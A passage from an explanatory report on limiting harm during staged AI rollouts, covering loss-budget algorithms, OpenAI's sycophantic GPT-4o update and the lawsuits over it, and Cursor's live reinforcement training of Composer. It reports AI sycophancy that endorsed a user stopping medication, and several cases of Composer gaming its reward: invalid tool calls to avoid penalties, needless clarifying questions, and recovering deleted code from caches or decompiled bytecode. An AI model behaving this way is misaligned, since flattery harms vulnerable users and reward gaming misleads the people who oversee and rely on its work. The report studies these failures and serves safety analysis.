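| Candidate gets worse at every stage | 18.28% |

When the effect was constant, the algorithm stayed well within the 5% tolerance. In the last condition, the candidate's average fell by one unit at each stage. The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it repeatedly underestimated the loss and assigned too many users to the candidate.

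Li and colleagues also compared their algorithm with a form of Thompson sampling from clinical trials. The simulated candidate began as harmful and improved until it was better than the incumbent. Thompson sampling gave it to too many users at first under some settings and increased its share too slowly under others, and it did not stay within the budget. This is a good reason not to rely on Thompson sampling to limit losses, but the comparison was uneven because Thompson sampling takes no budget as an input. Their own algorithm could fail to bring the same candidate to a 50% share when the budget and the risk tolerance were small. It reached that share faster when the company had reserved some of the budget for later stages.

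The algorithm's most realistic test was a simulation based on a six-stage LinkedIn rollout. Privacy rules prevented Li and colleagues from using individual data, so they simulated each user's outcome from the averages and variances of each stage. With a budget of −1,500, most of it reserved for later stages, the algorithm produced roughly the same schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen without an explicit budget. But the candidate in this rollout did at least as well as the incumbent at every stage, so the comparison does not test how the algorithm handles a harmful release. Neither version of the paper reports using the algorithm to control a release in production.

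### Harms the guarantee does not cover

The 5% limit depends on the company's initial beliefs. In the worked example, a candidate that loses 0.5 units per user is 3.5 standard deviations from what the company expects, so the algorithm treats it as almost impossible. If the candidate were that bad, the 259 users in the first stage would lose about 130 units on average, and that stage alone would exceed the budget about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues recommend starting with wide bell curves when the company knows little. This protects users but makes the first group much smaller.

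Only outcomes the company measures count towards the budget. If the outcome is the number of visits, dangerous advice that doesn't reduce visits uses none of the budget. Li and colleagues outline an extension that could count each user's worst effect across several measures, but they leave its numerical results to future work.

The method also handles rare, severe harm poorly, because it relies on averages and variances. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers a harm that the company values at 10,000 units, which is 100 times the budget in the worked example. There is a 97% chance that the first 259 users would include no such case, in which case the algorithm would enlarge the next group. Once 2,000 users had tried the candidate, the chance of at least one case would be 18%, above the 5% the company agreed to.

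The mathematics also assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. Spang measured the error this assumption can cause by capping video traffic on congested network links. An A/B test on one link suggested that capping made throughput 5% worse, but comparing a link with almost all traffic capped to one with almost none showed that capping made it 12% better. Sessions on the same link share its capacity, so capping some of them also helped the uncapped ones. The same kind of error could hide harm, for example if a recommendation system's candidate version promotes abusive posts and users of the incumbent version then see the replies.

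A fault that affects both groups equally uses up none of the budget. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a test on Microsoft News in which a configuration error removed the search box for both groups. User satisfaction fell sharply, but the comparison between the groups showed no change. The team detected the fault only when it compared the candidate's users with users outside the experiment, and then shut the experiment down. A budget for an AI system also needs a comparison with users outside the experiment, especially if the candidate and the incumbent share a cache, a memory or training data.

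Harm can also appear after the company has counted the outcomes. LinkedIn's stages lasted about six days on average, so a harm that takes a month to develop would not affect the size of any of the first four groups. Flattery from a chatbot may even raise the measured outcome at first, as in the GPT-4o update whose A/B tests did not detect its sycophancy.

Random assignment does avoid one common problem, an early audience that doesn't represent the whole population. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safe Velocity* that this often happens in phased rollouts. If the early users are staff or volunteers, they may be more skilled or more forgiving than other users, so a loss estimated from them may be too low.

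### LinkedIn's earlier limit

SQR, the method that Xu and colleagues published five years earlier, limits the loss per day. It defines the risk of moving to a share q of users as

**risk = size of the relative effect × share of traffic that meets the feature × q**

The people responsible for each measure set a tolerance τ, the most they would let any experiment move it in a day. Suppose a change could affect 10% of traffic and lowers revenue by 2% among the people who get it. Giving it to 25% of that traffic lowers total revenue by 0.05%, and giving it to 50% lowers total revenue by 0.1%. If τ is 0.05%, SQR can recommend the 25% share but not the 50% share. The formula also sets a minimum value for both the share of traffic a change could affect and the share of that traffic that gets it, so a very harmful change counts as too risky even when it reaches few people.

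Every day, SQR tests whether the risk of each possible next step is below τ. The test has at most a 20% chance of wrongly calling a risk tolerable and at most a 1% chance of wrongly calling it intolerable. LinkedIn accepted the 20% limit because it had other systems for catching bad experiments quickly. If the test is still undecided after seven days, SQR recommends increasing the share anyway. This rule suits a company worried about slow releases but is poor for harms that are hard to measure, because noisy data are more likely to leave the test undecided.

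The 20% limit also applies to one measure at a time, but LinkedIn monitors more than a hundred for most experiments. SQR recommends an increase if it classifies no measure as intolerable and at least 80% as tolerable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule has no theoretical guarantee.

The daily tolerance τ limits the loss on each day but not the total. A change that loses just under τ a day for 20 days causes twice the loss of one that does so for 10, but SQR treats them alike. Li and colleagues' budget covers the whole release, so a longer test uses more of it.

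### A limit that grows with traffic

Conservative bandits protect a proportion of the incumbent's performance. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point during a test. Let μ₀ be the incumbent's average reward, μ(s) the average reward of the version used at trial s, and α the fraction the company can afford to lose. With probability at least 1−δ, their algorithm ensures that

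**μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1−α) × μ₀ × t, for every t**

Each user served by the incumbent adds αμ₀ to an allowance for experiments. If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 10%, each adds 0.05. An untried candidate might earn nothing, which would use 0.45 of the allowance, so the algorithm serves nine users with the incumbent before it first tries a candidate. After that, it follows UCB whenever the worst plausible total would still meet the limit, and otherwise returns to the incumbent.

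This protection adds regret of order KL/(αμ₀), where K is the number of candidates and L grows slowly with the length of the test. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the extra regret. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They tested their algorithm on simulated data.

A proportional limit works for revenue, but it can be far too loose for rare harms. If the incumbent is harmless in 99.9% of conversations and the company protects 90% of that success rate, the limit permits harm in about 10% of conversations, a hundred times the current rate. To allow only one extra harm per 10,000 conversations, α would have to be about 0.0001. Even then, the permitted number of harms grows with traffic, while Li and colleagues' budget is fixed.

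Wu and colleagues apply their limit to expected rewards, so losses from bad luck do not count toward it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the total rewards actually received, which is more relevant to people harmed during a test.

### Checking a canary continuously

The LinkedIn algorithm changes the group size only between stages, so a disastrous candidate can keep harming users until the current stage ends. Engineers who monitor a canary release continuously can stop it sooner, but repeated checking makes conventional statistical tests unreliable. If someone checks a test ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

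Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by recalculating the margin of error after each observation and making it wider than a standard test would. With 95% confidence, the true difference lies within the margin at every check, so engineers can check the results as often as they like and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) notes that companies such as Netflix have used sequential tests to reduce the risk of new software.

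The paper applies its method to a canary test at a streaming service. Half of the devices in the test ran the new version. One measure was the delay before a video started to play. Adjusting for known differences between devices removed some of the random variation and shortened the test.

Anytime-valid tests limit false alarms but not harm. If the difference is small or the data are noisy, a canary can run for a long time without triggering an alarm, and every extra user adds to the loss. A company could use a loss budget to set the size of each group and a continuous test to end a bad stage early.

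### What companies have published

Xu and colleagues replayed SQR on 484 past LinkedIn experiments. It would have stopped 29% of them before they reached a 50% share: 9% at a 1% share, 3% at 5%, 4% at 10% and 13% at 25%. The replay also reached the 50% share in about half the time the real experiments had taken.

SQR measures the size of an effect in either direction, because an apparent improvement sometimes turns out to be bad. The 29% may therefore include successful changes, and it is not the share of releases that would have harmed users. All 484 experiments had spent at least a week at a 50% share, so the sample excludes any that LinkedIn's staff had stopped at a smaller share. The replay gives no estimate of the losses that earlier stopping would have prevented.

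Published detection times for technical faults are short. Amados (2026), in *The Data Canary*, describes a Netflix system that uses live traffic to check changes to the data behind its film and series catalogue. One corrupted set of data can affect millions of viewers at once, and the system detects problems in under ten minutes. Google's automated comparison needs at least five minutes of data, according to its *Canary Analysis*.

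If a chatbot has a million conversations a day, a 1% canary handles about 70 in ten minutes. This exposes few users to possible harm but also provides little evidence. Even if all of the roughly 35 conversations in a five-minute test were harmless, the true rate of harm could still be about 8%. Tests this short can catch a crash or a missing file, but they cannot detect the slight decline in quality that Anthropic took days or weeks to find in Claude Code.

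Figures on how many users were exposed and how much harm was avoided are much harder to find. Microsoft, for example, says its outside comparison group let it shut down the faulty News experiments quickly, but does not say how many people had lost their search box by then. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's staged rollouts prevent most of the harm from bad releases or only the most obvious part.

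### Loss limits for language models

Nobody seems to have published a loss limit like LinkedIn's for the release of a chatbot. Apart from SHPRR, the closest work from 2026 concerns other machine-learning models. Sadeghian and colleagues describe Drift2Act, a system that combines an anytime-valid limit on risk with responses that include retraining and rollback. They tested it on several data streams, including one with corrupted data meant to show the value of rollback. The rollbacks worked as designed, but methods that simply retrained the model did better overall.

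Those models make predictions that someone can later mark as right or wrong. A chatbot company would first have to decide which conversations were harmful, and could then score those as −1 and all others as 0. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of more than 30 extra harms over five stages. If it expects both versions to do harm in about 0.1% of conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for each rate, Li and colleagues' formula allows about 8,700 conversations in the first stage. A 1% canary on a service with a million conversations a day would reach that number in less than a day.

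The budget would then be only as reliable as the grading, which can be slow as well as inaccurate. If grading takes a week and the canary keeps running, the budget will always be missing about 70,000 conversations, eight times the size of the first group. The company could pause after each stage until the grading is complete, or count every ungraded conversation against the budget at a pessimistic rate.

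## The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. A small share of users had already tried the update in an A/B test and liked it. Within three days, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it because of complaints about its flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the update passed its checks.

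| Check | Subject | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
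| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

No check before the launch specifically measured flattery. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, while a flattering model harms well-meaning ones. OpenAI had to weigh the update's good metrics against the fact that a few testers disliked it. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

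The rollout began on a Thursday and reached everyone the next day. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

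OpenAI fully rolled back the update five days after its first release, whereas two of the three Claude Code faults lasted 34 and 15 days. But for most of those five days, the update was live for 100% of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had stopped the rollout at 1% over the weekend, the update would have reached at most about 5 million of them. With fewer people to complain, though, staff might have taken longer to notice the problem.

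### How ratings can reward flattery

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI said the April update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT said it was proud of a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

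OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

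Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest, critical reply gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.6 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fraction w of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. When w is above 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, so training makes flattery more common.

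OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this, although it gave no weights. The company believes that several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In the example, two changes could each leave w below 0.4 on their own but raise it above 0.4 together.

Users can also rate a reply long before they see the consequences of following it. Someone who is pleased to be told that quitting a job or a medicine is brave can press the button within seconds. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The danger of relying on such early reactions is greater when a company repeatedly retrains a model on those of its current users, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor have done.

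### The version called HH

In November 2025 the *New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a longer account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

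One member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off because its replies did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account is that testers worried about HH's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside that testing, but if the employees are right, the company had less excuse for releasing HH.

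Choosing among several versions by approval also favours flattery, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company has five candidates, and each one's approval score is the sum of how much it helps people and how much it flatters them. If the two qualities vary independently and by the same amount, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both helpfulness and flattery. The company could not tell from the score how much each quality contributed.

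### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

An A/B test with too few users can miss a real difference, and the usual remedy is to add more users. Adding users helps detect a fault only if the test's measure falls as the fault gets worse. OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and usage, and flattery can raise all three.

Suppose 70% of the current model's ratings are positive, compared with 72% for a sycophantic candidate. With 1,000 ratings for each version, two identical versions would differ by at least this much about a third of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that users prefer the candidate. With 10,000 ratings each, this would happen in about two of every thousand tests, and 100,000 each would practically rule out chance. More ratings would make the company more certain, correctly, that users prefer the candidate, but they wouldn't show whether it harms them.

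The methods for limiting losses would have failed in the same way. Thompson sampling run on these ratings would have moved users to HH faster. Li and colleagues' algorithm would have added each rise in approval to the budget as a gain and enlarged the next group.

The test was also a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up data. Any error in that data would have carried over from the training into the test.

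Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. But a company cannot assume that a rise in daily visits is good for users.

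A test on few people or none could have detected the fault if someone had graded the replies for sycophancy. If sycophantic replies rose from 5% to 10% of the total, for example, about 430 graded replies from each version would be enough to detect the change, by the usual formula for comparing two groups. Both versions could generate these replies from stored prompts, so no user would have to receive them.

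Detecting the effect on users' health is much harder. After releasing its next model, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. If an update raised that rate by a tenth, a test would need about 2.35 million users in each group to detect the increase, and a full release would affect another 56,000 people. A small A/B test therefore cannot show that an update is safe for vulnerable users, even with the right measure. It is more practical to measure the model behaviour that puts them at risk.

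### A few days of HH and a longer record of GPT-4o

Neither of OpenAI's two statements on the update includes an estimate of how many people it harmed. Such an estimate would be difficult because excess harm depends on the version used for comparison, and the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

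So comparing HH only with GG would have understated the problem. Lonkar's proposal to compare each update with a fixed older version would suit this case, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They do not attribute these cases to HH, and they describe people who used the chatbot for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer of 2025. The number of reported cases is also a poor guide to how many crises the chatbot caused, because many people never contact a journalist, and some of those who did might have had a crisis without it.

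The best-known death came before the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents his parents. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT was already discussing methods of suicide with him in January. If that is right, the case concerns GPT-4o's general design rather than the April A/B test.

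GPT-4o also remained available after the scandal. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested. OpenAI later scheduled its retirement for 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, possibly about 100,000 people, still chose it daily. Some of them may have benefited from a warm and patient chatbot, but any test based on preference or return visits would have counted their loyalty in the model's favour even if it came from dependence.

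### The lawsuits

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in early November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), these seven suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early and ignored internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Later that month, OpenAI responded to the Raines' suit by saying that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

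San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve cases together in February. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the families, describes them as claims that GPT-4o is a defective product, so they cover far more than one update. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years.

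The number had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that its emotional intimacy is a design defect.

OpenAI also faces other lawsuits. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against the company over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate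 users and build dependence. These are allegations, and a court that accepted them would still have to decide what the chatbot caused in each case.

The litigation could eventually make public the A/B results for HH, the size of the test group and why OpenAI decided to launch. The plaintiffs expect to obtain terabytes of electronic data and to question OpenAI's staff.

### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback OpenAI made a long list of commitments. The main ones were to:

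- block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to spot checks by experts
- run an "alpha" phase before some launches, in which volunteers try the model and comment on it directly
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
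- let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI has kept the last promise. By November 2025 customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and later models came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These options have a weakness as protection against sycophancy, because a person drawn to flattery can choose the friendliest setting.

Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's media organisation Common Sense Media found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, as many of the documented crises did. OpenAI researchers have since published an offline evaluation method that forecasts a model's misbehaviour by replaying past conversations.

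The promises about internal decisions are harder to check. When a company blocks a launch, outsiders may never know that a release was being considered. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only for "some cases", so it could skip the phase before any particular launch without breaking the commitment. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

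The commercial pressure that favoured HH also returned. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to the *New York Times*. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A growth target gives staff a reason to prefer whichever candidate brings people back, though it does not prove that the company had stopped giving weight to its testers' objections.

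### Did the fault need live users to find it?

OpenAI argues that evaluations will never catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. The April release gives this argument some support, because users began complaining almost at once and within three days had exposed a fault that the offline evaluations had missed.

But the A/B test was real use too, and its results favoured the update. The complaints were more informative because people described the problem in their own words, while the test measured reactions only through ratings and visits. OpenAI could have asked a few hundred people in the test group what they thought of the replies, and the planned alpha phase would do something similar. But volunteers may not be typical users, and people in a delusional state are unlikely to report that the chatbot agrees with them too much.

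Critics reply that the company did not need live users to discover this fault. Georgetown Law points out that public test sets for sycophancy already existed and that OpenAI's own Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

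The critics have the better case here because OpenAI knew what fault to look for. It had a name for the fault, a written rule against it and staff who suspected it. Live tests are harder to replace when nobody knows what to look for. Existing test sets might have missed part of the problem, since testing whether a model gives in to a user's stated opinion doesn't show whether it encourages a delusion. But even an imperfect test would have given the testers who had doubts a number to weigh against the A/B results.

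Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told affected users that the replies they received raised safety concerns. OpenAI published its explanations on its website, and the rollback changed only later replies. Someone whom ChatGPT had praised for stopping medication could have missed both and still believed the decision was sound.

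## Cursor's coding model trained on its users' reactions

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, was an early public failure of an AI system exposed to its users. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company said in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016). It is less certain that Tay learned these responses from its users. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the worst tweets to a "repeat after me" command that let anyone dictate a post. The blogger, who had no access to Tay's code, first claimed that Tay reused this text with other people, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it. Microsoft did design Tay to reuse users' words in its replies and tweets, according to MIT Technology Review (2016), and some offensive posts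 did not follow the command. However, nobody has established that users' messages caused Tay's worst posts to other people.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, deliberately trains on its users' reactions and has published how it does so. Its model Composer is an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor had more than a million daily users in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build by December, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

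### A new version every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training loop with six steps:

1. Cursor gives users the latest checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights.
2. The editor records how they respond to its work, over billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code).
3. Software turns these responses into rewards.
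4. A training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through regression tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the loop starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions in a day. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a canary stage between the tests and the release, or say what share of users gets each version.

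Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, but it finds the user much harder to simulate than the computer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes tell that a session is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

A short cycle limits the harm from a fault that users dislike immediately, because the next update makes it rarer. But if a fault raises the reward, every update makes it more common. Small declines can also add up unnoticed over the roughly 34 versions in a week, unless Cursor compares each version with a fixed older one, as Lonkar proposes.

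### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, its autocomplete model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its rewards: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

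**0.75p − 0.25(1−p) = p − 0.25**

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A version trained with a more complicated form of these rewards made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from interrupting people less.

Both models learn by a method called policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights from this equation:

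**gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the action)**

The average covers the actions of the model being trained. An update changes how the model acts, so records of the old version no longer give a correct average. Suppose the old version often deleted comments, and the new one rarely does but sometimes renames files without being asked. The old records contain no renamed files, so training on them cannot teach the model to stop doing this. They also contain many deleted comments, so further training on them would keep correcting a fault that has almost gone. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on stale data can push a behaviour past the point where changing it still helps.

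Collecting fresh data therefore requires releasing each new version to users, who are the first to encounter its new mistakes. For Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, each version handles 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, which is wide exposure even with frequent updates.

Live training also needs more data than simulation does. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, said in the same interview as Cassano that a simulation can give a model the same task 16 or 128 times, so training can favour the attempts that went better than average. A real user's request produces only one attempt, and if it fails, it is hard to tell whether the answer was bad or the task was hard. A failed live attempt also gives someone a bad result instead of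 only wasting computing time, so Cursor puts a model into the live loop only when it is already good enough for people to want to use it.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the live training of Composer 1.5 on people using Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for them. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
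| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no sample size, margin of error or starting rate for its A/B figures, and does not say how long an edit had to survive to count. It also does not report how many checkpoints failed the regression tests, or how many passed and then turned out worse. The checkpoints that failed harmed nobody, because Cursor stopped them before release. All the harm would have come from those that passed and then turned out worse, and it cannot be measured from the A/B figures.

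The improvements are small but could easily be real. If 10% of replies drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean one fewer dissatisfied follow-up in about 320 replies. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting this would take about 142,000 replies from each version, which a service with a million daily users can collect quickly. But two of these measures, like ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, depend on what users notice, so code with an unnoticed bug can score well on both because it is kept and draws no complaint.

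### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a good reward, or avoids a bad one, without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases of it from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

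Invalid calls could become more common without earning any reward. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at 20% of a certain kind of difficult task. Honest attempts earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Invalid calls drop out of the data, so training neither rewards nor penalizes them. As honest attempts become rarer, invalid calls make up a larger share of the model's actions.

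Users probably saw steps fail on the tasks where they most needed help, but Jackson and colleagues do not describe how this affected users or how Cursor noticed the fault. The company fixed it by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of what the company calls a quirk, the reward did not discourage asking too many. Users got more questions and fewer edits. Through monitoring, staff noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling, and they changed the reward to stabilize that share.

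The Tab rewards work in a similar way, since showing no suggestion earns 0 and a rejected suggestion is penalized. This is intended for autocomplete, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But if someone asks an agent to repair a program and it responds with another question, the program is still broken.

This second fault could also have improved a test result. For example, if 70 of 100 requests are safe and 30 are risky, and users keep 90% of the safe edits and 50% of the risky ones, they keep 78 edits when Composer edits every time. If it instead asks a question on half of the risky requests, they keep about 70 out of 85. The share of edits kept rises from 78% to 83%, although users get fewer useful edits. Nothing indicates that Cursor's published gain arose this way, but the company does not say whether it measured kept edits as a share of edits made or of requests.

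### Does every exploit become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. Each attempted hack therefore serves as a bug report that the company can use to improve the training. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

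That condition is the weak point, because reward hacking happens when the reward does not capture what users want. In both disclosed cases users may well have been annoyed, but the rewards did not reflect it. In the case of the invalid calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that showed the fault. The exploits did lead to repairs, as one would expect from the argument, but Cursor explains the discovery of only one of them. Staff found the needless questions by monitoring a separate measure, the share of replies with edits, rather than through the reward.

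Similar monitoring of how a model gets its score can also reveal bugs in simulations, without live users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial training tasks in which the company deleted features from programs and had the model rebuild them. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both, and no customer received the results.

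An offline test could probably have found the needless questions too. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests for the opposite fault, in which the model edits code when the user only asked a question. The same method would work with stored requests that clearly call for an edit. Broken tool calls are even easier to count. However, these tests are easier to think of in hindsight.

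Cursor's argument is strongest for faults that a programmer notices within minutes, such as code that won't run. Most programmers can judge code better than chatbot users can judge medical advice, and they can usually undo a bad edit. But users may like something that harms them. If an agent deletes a failing test so that the rest pass, a hurried programmer may be satisfied and keep the change. The people who later use the program are harmed, and Cursor gets no signal from them.

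### When the code fails months later

Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues. Many software faults take far longer to appear. A security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and an inefficient database query may work well until the company has many more customers.

Suppose Composer can repair a program in two ways. Users keep the quick repair 95% of the time, but it causes a serious failure within a year in 5% of cases. They keep the careful repair 90% of the time, and it causes such a failure in 1% of cases. A reward based on the first hour favours the quick repair, 0.95 to 0.90. If each failure does ten times as much harm as a kept edit does good, the net value is 0.45 for the quick repair and 0.80 for the careful one. Collecting more reactions would not correct this error, as with ChatGPT's ratings.

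Waiting for the later results would conflict with the need for fresh data. If a fault appeared after 90 days, Cursor could have released more than 400 newer checkpoints. The report would concern a model Cursor had already replaced, so Cursor could not use it directly in the policy gradient equation. Engineers could still respond by writing a new regression test or changing the reward, but this takes human work outside the five-hour loop.

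The delay also increases the harm. If Composer made a million edits a day and one in 10,000 had a flaw that took 90 days to appear, programmers would have accepted up to 9,000 flawed edits before the first one failed. Returning the model to an older checkpoint would not remove those edits from the programmers' code.

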